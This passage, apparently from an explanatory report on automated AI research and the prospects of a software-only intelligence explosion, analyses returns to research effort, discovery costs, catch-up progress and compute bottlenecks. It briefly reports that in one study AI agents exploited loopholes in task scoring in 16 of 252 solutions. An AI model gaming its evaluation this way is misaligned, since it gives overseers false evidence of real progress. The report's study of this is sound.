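The evidence is much thinner for the fields where the researchers measured effort by counting authors. For each one, they had only a single average growth rate for software, so they could not check whether the growth law fits. Their median estimates were all above 1, but they could not rule out values below 1 with much confidence in any of these fields. For image recognition, the 90% range was 0.8 to 2.4. Some of the studies also measured the wrong kind of efficiency. For example, the one on reinforcement learning (training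 by trial and error) measured how much practice a system needs, not how much computing power.

The figure for algorithms in general is even less reliable. Eth and Davidson took the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, and divided it by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. But nearly half of the families had hardly improved, so the median falls close to the boundary between those families and the ones that did improve. A slightly different selection of families could have given a much lower figure.

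Overall, Eth and Davidson judged that r is roughly between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for a fixed stock of chips.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's median of 1.2 starts from the estimate for image recognition and adjusts it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | – | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
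| Post-training brings further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall before full automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The image recognition study measured how efficiently developers can train a system of fixed ability. The first adjustment is needed because developers could instead use efficiency gains to train a better system, which may help research more than running extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of software, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought chose 2. The second adjustment, for post-training, is a rough guess.

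The reduction for experiment compute is harder to reconcile with the rest of the model. Some of researchers' past progress came from having more and more compute for experiments. Forethought's median gives labour and compute equal weight. If both had grown at the same rate, compute would account for half of past progress, and holding it fixed should halve r from 4 to 2. Applying the remaining adjustments proportionally would then give a final r of about 0.8, and progress would slow down.

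Forethought explains its smaller reduction by arguing that the most informative experiments are about as large as frontier training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers can't run many more such experiments than before. That may be right. By the growth law, a reduction of only a quarter makes sense if the supply of useful experiments grew about a third as fast as labour. But nobody has measured that growth rate, and it determines whether the final estimate is above or below 1.

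The adjustment for hardware scale is based on two estimates of doubling time for image recognition. OpenAI estimated 16 months for one fixed level of performance, and Epoch AI estimated nine months while allowing for growing scale. Part of the difference may be because OpenAI's target was easy to reach. For language models, the doubling times are 13 months at a fixed scale and seven months with growing budgets, which gives a similar ratio. But most of the fixed-scale gain came from the one-off switch to transformers, and excluding that switch would justify a far larger downward adjustment.

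The last adjustment assumes that training efficiency improves by three more orders of magnitude by 2030, and that r falls by 0.17 for each one. The adjustment depends on the distance to the ceiling, which is uncertain, and r would fall faster if the ceiling were nearer.

Forethought's appendix checks the result by counting only lower running costs and ignoring greater capability. It starts from the same 1.4, lowers it to about 1 to convert training efficiency into running efficiency, then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for other methods, such as distillation. The paper concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above 1, but the check omits the reductions for experiment compute, hardware scale and falling returns. Applying them in the same proportions would leave r between about 0.3 and 0.6. The conclusion that progress would accelerate therefore depends heavily on the value of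 greater capability, which is the hardest part to measure.

Forethought treats 1.2 as a rough estimate, allowing r to be up to three times higher or lower, with probability spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that distribution lies above 1. The paper's probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate comes from this choice of range, not from a statistical test.

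### Counting researchers and chips

In a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill tried to estimate the returns to research effort for language models directly. Their first method measured that effort by the number of published papers on language processing. It gave a higher central estimate than those for image recognition or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90% range was above 1.

Ho and Whitfill's second method used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and the efficiency of language models about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, based on how AI companies divide their research budgets. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the weighted growth rate of compute and labour gives a λ/β of about 0.95. If compute is fixed, only labour's third counts, which lowers the figure to about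 0.3, close to Bloom's figure for the whole economy. They note that the same correction would bring all their estimates below 1, including those based on papers.

Neither measure of effort is good, because both leave out research that helped improve language models. A count of language papers leaves out work from other fields, which contributed a lot. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network and came largely from work on images. Figures for OpenAI leave out what it learned from universities and competitors. But including every paper on images would add a great deal of research that never helped language models.

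These omissions could make the estimates too low. Universities have probably added researchers and computing power more slowly than AI companies have, so a broader measure of effort would grow more slowly. The same improvement in software would then have taken fewer doublings of effort, and the estimated returns would be higher. Erdil and colleagues point out that the choice of measure matters most in new fields, where a narrow group of specialists can grow many times faster than the wider community it draws on.

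The measure of output is also poor. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up. They acknowledge that some earlier estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They consider that unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either value alone. This hope has some basis, because λ and β are hard to separate when effort and output both rise steadily, while their ratio is much easier to estimate.

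Hardware and software have improved at similar rates for a long time, and Epoch AI takes this as a hint that software progress may depend on hardware progress. Faster chips let researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. If software progress does depend on hardware, data from a period of rapidly growing compute can't show what labour would achieve without that growth. Forethought's formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for some missing compute, but other researchers dispute this.

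### Beyond the range of the data

The forecasts go far beyond anything observed, a problem that better data would not remove. Jones designed his law for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Forethought applies it to an abrupt 900-fold increase in research labour, followed by further growth of many orders of magnitude. A curve that fits slow growth well may be badly wrong for growth this fast.

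One flaw in the growth law is that it allows a large enough workforce to make any amount of progress within a few minutes. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by Phil Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase in research can achieve. This alternative avoids the problem, but it is even harder to estimate from the available data.

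The law also treats smarter researchers as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill observe that even unlimited copies of GPT-2 would be of little use. If greater intelligence is worth far more than greater numbers, returns could be higher than the estimates suggest. But if research output is also measured by intelligence, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would make returns lower. There is very little evidence on how to convert between these measures.

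Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the historical data, and they recommend experiments instead. For example, an AI company could randomly give some researchers more compute than others and compare the improvements each group finds. That would separate the effect of compute from the effect of labour, which is impossible with historical data while both keep growing.

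Such experiments would have to continue over several generations of AI to show how quickly improvements get harder to find, because one trial could measure only how much researchers benefit from compute this year. The most informative trials would test methods at the frontier, which takes as much computing power as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

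## Why can discovering a method cost more than using it?

Using a known training recipe costs only the price of the chip time for one run. Finding the recipe also requires paying for its developers' time and for the computing power to test every idea, including the ones that failed. The NanoGPT speedrun contest gives a rough idea of the difference. At the March 2026 record, a run took about 86 seconds on eight chips, which costs roughly 60 cents if each chip rents for $3 an hour. METR (2026) interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400 at $150 an hour. Finding a 1% improvement therefore costs about 4,000 times as much as running the recipe once, before counting the chips used for testing.

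METR calls its estimate highly uncertain, but the gap would still be large even if the figure were wrong by a factor of ten. At the contest's scale, a discovery that saved 1% would pay for itself only after about 400,000 runs. On a $100 million frontier training run, it would save $1 million, so an expensive discovery can still be a good investment. Testing at that scale also costs far more. METR points out that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training compute before they can accurately measure how a new pre-training method performs on a frontier model.

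### A search through a hundred ideas

Suppose a developer has 100 ideas, one of which works, and can test each with 1% of the compute of a full training run. Testing them all takes as much compute as a full run, and training the model then takes a second full run. A follower who knows which idea works only has to train the model. The table shows how the compute needed for the search changes with what the developer knows and how good the tests are.

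| Situation | Cost of the search, in full training runs |
|---|---|
| A follower already knows which idea works | 0 |
| A rumour narrows the choice to 10 ideas, and each test takes 1% of a full run | 0.1 |
| Any of the 100 ideas might work, and each test takes 1% | 1 |
| Any of the 100 might work, and each test takes 10% | 10 |
| Each test takes 1%, but a tenth of the bad ideas pass and need a full run to rule out | about 11 |

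In the third and fourth rows, a developer who stops at the first success would do about half as much searching on average. But a modern recipe combines many discoveries. If finding each of ten improvements took as much compute as one full run, the first developer has used ten runs' worth of compute on searching, while a follower can use all ten improvements in a single run.

Papers and the speedrun's records mostly show successes, so it is hard to know how many ideas fail for each one that works. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that papers contain tidy accounts of methods that came from trial and error, and that researchers might never have run some of the experiments if they had cost twice as much. The commenter gives no data, but in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021),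 Sharan Narang and others at Google re-tested many proposed changes to the transformer and found that most did not meaningfully improve it. Those ideas had already passed their inventors' own tests, so the failure rate among untested ideas is presumably higher.

Followers can benefit from knowing that a method works even if its discoverer keeps the details secret. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, but others could see from the model's results that reasoning training was worth pursuing. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, then seemed to catch up within months while using less training compute. In the table, OpenAI's announcement moved its competitors from the third row towards the second.

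### When small tests mislead

Small tests reduce the compute needed for a search only if their results predict what happens in large models. Yi Tay and others at Google compared ten model designs at a range of sizes in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another. Some methods still help at larger sizes, but less. The speedrun's methods, for example, saved less compute when Jordan tried them on a model twelve times larger.

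Tests much smaller than a training run can also mislead. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 report by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how the AI model Kimi K3 tried to improve Muon, the training method invented for the speedrun. Kimi K3 simulated one step of Muon numerically and found settings that made the step almost perfectly accurate. In real training, those settings gave a slightly higher loss than the standard ones (3.289 instead of 3.287). The simulation took almost no computing power, but it measured only the accuracy of one step, and improving that accuracy did not improve training.

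Small tests can also make a good idea look worthless. This is likely for scale-dependent improvements and for reasoning training, which works only if a model already gets some answers right. A model that solves one problem in ten earns a reward about once every ten attempts, but a model that solves one in a million needs about a million attempts for each reward and learns almost nothing. Someone who tried reasoning training on the small models of 2019 could have run a careful experiment and reasonably given up. Somebody had to train a much stronger and more expensive model before anyone could find out that the idea worked.

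How much compute discovery takes as AI advances depends on how large the tests need to be. If a useful test always takes 1% of the compute of a full run, then every tenfold increase in the size of training runs means each search takes ten times as much compute, even if good ideas are as common as before. If researchers can extrapolate from tests of a fixed size, the search takes a smaller share of compute relative to the run it improves as runs grow. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM was visible in small runs, which suggests that extrapolation can work. It is harder for reasoning training, because a series of very small models might have shown no trend.

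### Evolution's search

Evolution is the extreme case of a search that took far more computation than using its result does. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons and the first humans. She assumed about 10^25 FLOP per second across all the animals alive at a time, mostly very small ones, for about 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. One human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP on a similar estimate, so the search used 10^17 times as much computation. Every child inherits the result in its genome and does not have to repeat the search.

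This comparison shows that a method can take little compute to use even if finding it required an enormous search. It does not show that AI developers face a similar gap, because evolution is a very inefficient search. It changes genomes at random, and each test takes a lifetime and yields little information beyond the number of surviving offspring. Selection also favored reproduction whether or not intelligence helped, so most of the 10^41 FLOP occurred in animals that stayed simple. Researchers, by contrast, can work out why an idea failed and deliberately change several things at once.

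AI research shows that people search far more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is about 200 trillion times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. AI developers have used a tiny fraction of evolution's compute to find methods that produce very capable systems. However, they had a large head start, because evolution had already produced the researchers and the people who wrote the text that models learn from.

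Finding intelligence by evolution could also take more than 10^41 FLOP on average. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that people can only ask how intelligence evolved on a planet where it did evolve, however unlikely that was. Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on one suitable planet in a billion. The inhabitants of that planet would see only their own successful search, which took 10^41 FLOP. But if the search on every planet used that much computation, the average computation per success would be 10^50 FLOP, including the failed searches.

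Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that this selection effect cannot distort, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses are good at solving problems, although their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple animal. Humans would find that every step in their own ancestry had happened however unlikely it was, but they could exist without clever octopuses, so octopuses are evidence that some steps towards intelligence are not extremely unlikely. They provide much less evidence about abilities that only humans have, such as complex language. The gap of 17 orders of magnitude could therefore underestimate how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, and it almost certainly greatly overestimates how much searching AI developers need to do.

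### Catching up with an existing result

The difference between discovering a method and using it also affects how progress is measured. Catch-up progress is the fall in the cost of reaching a capability that someone has already reached, while frontier progress is the discovery of methods that reach new capabilities. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, measured catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

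The researcher tracked the least training compute that models from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach each of several levels on an index that averages ten tests. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold in a weighted average. Estimates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two models. After considering other evidence, the researcher estimated an overall decline of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

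Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a similar result. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests despite using roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, compute needs would fall about 40-fold in a year.

In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the estimate depended on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute for their ability that any later model would look efficient by comparison. When the researcher excluded both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×, so the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers are more likely to have trained newer models for the tests, and partly because reasoning models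 need less compute to train but more to run. But both agreed that catch-up progress is much faster than 3× a year, the best-known estimate for pre-training.

Followers know that the capability is possible and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also train on data that a stronger model has written, or distil that model directly. The MIRI researcher argues that an estimate of catch-up progress should include these gains, because followers can use existing models. Including them is right for predicting how soon many organisations will be able to build a system as good as today's best, but it makes the estimate less useful for predicting how soon somebody will build a better one.

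Measured rates of catch-up leave out the compute used to search for a method, so fast catch-up does not show that discovery took little compute. Suppose a leading developer uses 10^27 FLOP on failed experiments and then trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. A year later, a follower matches it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The measured rate is 20-fold a year, and it would have been the same if the leader had found the method on the first attempt. The omitted compute may well exceed the compute for final training, since Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute on experiments rather than final training runs.

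Release dates can also exaggerate the pace, as they did for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI released Grok 3, and Claude reached the same level on the index, apparently with far less compute. As the MIRI researcher acknowledges, nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week, so Anthropic must have developed its methods earlier.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also follow the frontier closely. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they lagged the best models by about three months on average, so developers can reproduce a capability quickly once it exists. Some of these developers, such as DeepSeek, also invent methods, and some of the fall in compute needs comes from new ideas for doing an old task with less compute. For this reason, the MIRI researcher suggests that rapid catch-up is, if anything, weak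 evidence against the view that ideas are running out. But we can't infer from it how fast the frontier would move. If the leaders stopped finding ways to reach new capabilities, followers would soon have no new results to reproduce.

### Agents that reproduce known improvements

Experiments with AI agents, which can write code and run experiments by themselves, allow a more direct comparison between using a method and finding one. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the training code for one record and had to make training faster. The researchers measured how much of the next human record's speedup the agent recovered. If that record had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent got it down to 9, the agent had recovered 50%.

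Some agents got no help, while others got one or more hints about how the next record had worked, given as pseudocode, a description in words or a short paper. The researchers tested four models from early 2025 with several search strategies, in 6,840 runs that averaged about ten hours each.

Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the human improvement on average. Agents using OpenAI's o3-mini, generally the best model with hints, recovered about 40% with the outline code and up to 46% with all three hints. Information about the answer therefore helped a great deal, as the simple case of the hundred ideas would suggest. But even agents that knew what to change recovered no more than half of the improvement. When o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first one, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

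The simple case assumed that a follower only has to do the training run. In practice, followers also need knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings to adjust when adding a new component. DeepSeek's R1 model did worse when given any single hint than when given none, apparently because it introduced bugs when it attempted complicated changes. Mistakes like these can make a follower think a good method doesn't work.

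More recent agents make the same kind of mistake, though less often. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to reduce the number of training steps in a version of the contest that allows changes only to the training method and its settings. They often tested a new method without readjusting basic settings, then dropped it when it performed badly. They abandoned SOAP, an alternative to Muon, early on, but both agents' best recipes later included a version of it.

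Still, reproduction is getting easier. *RECLAIM* (2026) reports that recent models have almost mastered CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun the code released with research papers. Rerunning finished code is much easier than rebuilding a method from a description, but for a follower who has the code, the search may now take very little effort.

Prime Intellect's agents were much better at using other people's ideas than at finding their own. In about 10,000 training runs, they lowered the number of steps to 2,930, below a human result of 2,990. They could read the contest's public submissions, and their best recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a change that a human contestant had proposed. In one session, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents proposed many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. The company describes the experiments as informal, and its staff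 intervened about 100 times across all sessions, so one failed session does not show that such agents can never find anything new.

### Agents that have to search

In August 2026, Prime Intellect published a larger experiment in which agents had no internet access. It gave 18 models a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600. The strongest agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

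This result is limited evidence that discovery can take few resources. The agents knew that a better method existed, which is useful information, and none of them produced a fundamentally new one. Everything that worked resembled published ideas, which the models may have learned about in training. The result does show that strong models can find the right combination of known ideas without being told which ones to use. Prime Intellect also cites a similar experiment by the AI company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in under three days.

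Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and the best models did better mainly because they tested ideas more carefully. Weaker models rejected a whole group of ideas after one noisy run, while stronger ones repeated uncertain tests and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Claude Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and one late test saved 31 steps. 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, so testing every pair at 1% of a full run would take as much compute as about 50 full runs. A researcher with a good sense of which pairs to try can skip most of those tests.

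In the speedrun, an agent at least has a defined measure to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions without a score to maximise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate budget for chips. The people who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work.

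The agents did all the engineering without human help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had reasonable ideas, since their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches, but they searched among those ideas badly. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, rejected them after weak results and moved on to less interesting ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money alone would probably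 not have helped much.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the failure was specific to one model. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It made no novel contribution either.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harsher. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The original authors had months and much more computing time, so the comparison does not show how well people would have done in six days. The reviewers' specific complaints are better evidence than their scores, because the complaints concern the choice of data and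 faulty reasoning, which extra time would not necessarily have fixed.

Other studies find that agents seldom come up with new methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that agents produced for AI research tasks and judged only three novel. Another 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring, which suggests that agents found it easier to discover a flaw in the test than a new method. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. The agents were good at catching errors when they could run the code, but had few new ideas.

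These low figures should be compared with figures for human research, but those are mostly missing. Most human research is not very novel either. METR examined the four speedrun records that the contest credited partly to AI agents and found no deep ideas in them, but they did not look much different from recent human records.

### Discoveries that are cheap to check

AI systems have, however, made discoveries of their own, which rules out the strong claim that they can only reproduce what people have already found. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method need. It also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% by speeding up a calculation used in training. In 2026, OpenAI's proofs lowered the matrix multiplication exponent further than decades of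 human work had.

They also fit the view that the compute needed for each test largely determines the compute needed for a discovery. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, then runs each version and keeps those that score best. A computer can do this thousands of times if each test is quick. Checking a proof does not require training a model. When tests take this little compute, a system can work despite a very high failure rate, whereas a developer who needs a large training run for each test can fail only a few times.

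Some parts of AI research are more like AlphaEvolve's tasks than like the search for a better pre-training method. METR expects some improvements in post-training, and in running finished models, to be cheap to check. Automated search could therefore reduce the cost of discovery in these areas first. It would help less with methods whose benefits appear only in the largest models, unless researchers also find small tests that predict the results of large runs.

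## Which practical constraints could stop progress first?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed physicists to design them and factories to make their fuel. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion column, cites a historian's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Doubling the number of physicists would not have doubled the supply of uranium.

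If AI systems take over AI researchers' work, labour will become abundant, but laboratories will still need chips to test ideas, and time and data to train models. A shortage of any of these could hold progress back, but only if extra labour cannot make up for it.

### How well labour can replace compute

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a laboratory keeps its costs down by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other, but below 1, the scarce input sets a limit on output that no amount of the other can overcome. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

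The growth law for software combined labour and compute in a way that assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. A more general formula allows any elasticity, σ:

R = (α · L^ρ + (1−α) · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose labour and experiment compute have equal weight, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 900, the increase Forethought imagined when AI systems replace human researchers. If the elasticity is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of labour times compute, so research input rises 30-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research input is 1 / (0.5/900 + 0.5), or about 1.998. Adding more labour shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero, but the second stays at 0.5, so research input can never reach 2.

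| Elasticity | Research input with 900 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | none |
| 1 | 30 | none |
| 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 | 2 |

The pace of progress rises less than research input if researchers duplicate each other's work. With Forethought's median allowance for duplication, a 30-fold increase in research input makes progress about eight times faster, and a twofold increase makes it 1.5 times faster. The limits also depend on weighting the inputs equally. If labour had two-thirds of the weight, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 3.

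Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips depends on the elasticity. If it is above 1, AI labour can eventually do nearly all the work, and progress accelerates as long as improvements don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next percentage gain easier to find. But then a constant number of human researchers could produce runaway progress without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

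### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, and measured how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

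They also tried a version that counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment must be close in size to the largest training runs, or at least a fixed fraction of that size. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

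The answers differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while frontier training runs grow a hundredfold, a test that uses 1% of a frontier run's compute costs ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. They seem to have been replacing labour with cheaper compute if the relevant price is that of a FLOP. If it is the price of an experiment, they seem to have kept paying for something that was getting more expensive, presumably because researchers could not replace it.

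The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute on experiments also casts doubt on the ratio. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Most of the variation in the data also comes from companies steadily expanding their training runs, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices.

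The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and the original estimate is above it. The difference may not matter for a long time, since with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow research input to rise about 325-fold. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check. Whether a compute shortage would soon limit progress therefore depends mostly on whether research needs experiments near frontier scale.

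### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Sceptics of a software-only acceleration have also borrowed estimates from other industries. An Epoch AI post, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. The post argues that if AI research were similar, a shortage of compute would end any software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. It concedes that there is no known good estimate for AI research itself.

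Forethought gives several reasons to doubt the comparison. In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by a factor of about two, whereas forecasts about AI involve factors of hundreds or millions. The studies measure the effect of more workers, so they are little help in predicting the effect of cleverer or faster ones. Estimates of elasticity also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff will have idle workers, but over a decade it can redesign production to use them. AI researchers who think quickly might redesign AI research in days or weeks.

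Forethought also cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one than if they were all as good as the median one. That would already reach the maximum speed-up that an elasticity of 0.7 allows, and researchers better than the best human are presumably possible. But the survey is weak evidence because it consists of eight people's guesses about a hypothetical workforce.

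It would be more direct to ask researchers how much they would slow down if they lost nine-tenths of their compute. With equal weights, research input would fall to 43% of its original level if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour were 2, to 32% if it were 1 and to 18% if it were 0.5. Answers this close together would be hard to tell apart in a survey, and small changes in compute or staff reveal little about the effect of a very large one. Yet the three elasticities imply completely different futures once labour grows 900-fold.

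A stronger reply to the sceptics is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson give the example of a method so efficient that a laptop could train a model as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments that once needed a data centre. The number of experiments would grow along with the amount of labour, even without more chips.

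More efficient methods reduce the compute needed for experiments on models of a fixed capability, but not for near-frontier experiments. They make frontier models more capable too, and a test that uses 1% of a frontier run's compute takes as much compute as before. Researchers can get around this limit by learning from smaller tests. If a test with a thousandth of a frontier run's compute is informative enough, they can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full run. But this gain happens only once. For labour to keep replacing compute, researchers would have to keep learning from tests that are smaller and smaller relative to the frontier.

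Some extrapolation across this distance is possible. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a chosen recipe will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which of fifty new ideas will still help at that scale.

Forethought also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, yet there is no clear sign of a slowdown. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't settle what would happen on a fixed stock of chips, because many of the measured gains came from growing training compute.

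AI researchers could also save compute by finding bugs before an experiment starts, or by stopping it as soon as the result is clear. They could concentrate on areas that need little compute, such as prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide up a task). Forethought argues that developers need only one productive route, so the route least dependent on compute may determine the pace. That is plausible for a while, but each route presumably has diminishing returns.

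AI systems that do research also run on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute these systems use as a possible bottleneck separate from experiment compute. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and uses half of them to run AI researchers, it can run only half as many experiments of a given size.

Forethought concludes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would become a serious obstacle only in the later stages of an acceleration. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Even if the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, though, the compute shortage would matter fairly early. Multiplying labour by 900 raises research input tenfold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 30-fold at 1. Multiplying labour by 100,000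 raises it 20-fold and 316-fold, respectively.

### The time a training run takes

Developers have to train a new model before it can help with research. If training cycles never got shorter, they could hold progress to a steady rate, as in Ord's example of a speed limit. Hiring more AI researchers would not help once they had run out of work before the next model was ready.

Developers can get around this constraint by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Suppose a run takes 100 days and researchers then make training ten times more efficient. They could train the next model for 50 days on the same chips, using half as much actual compute, and still have five times as much effective compute as before. If they found another tenfold gain during those 50 days, the run after that could take 25 days. But each model would be less capable than if it had been trained for the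 full 100 days.

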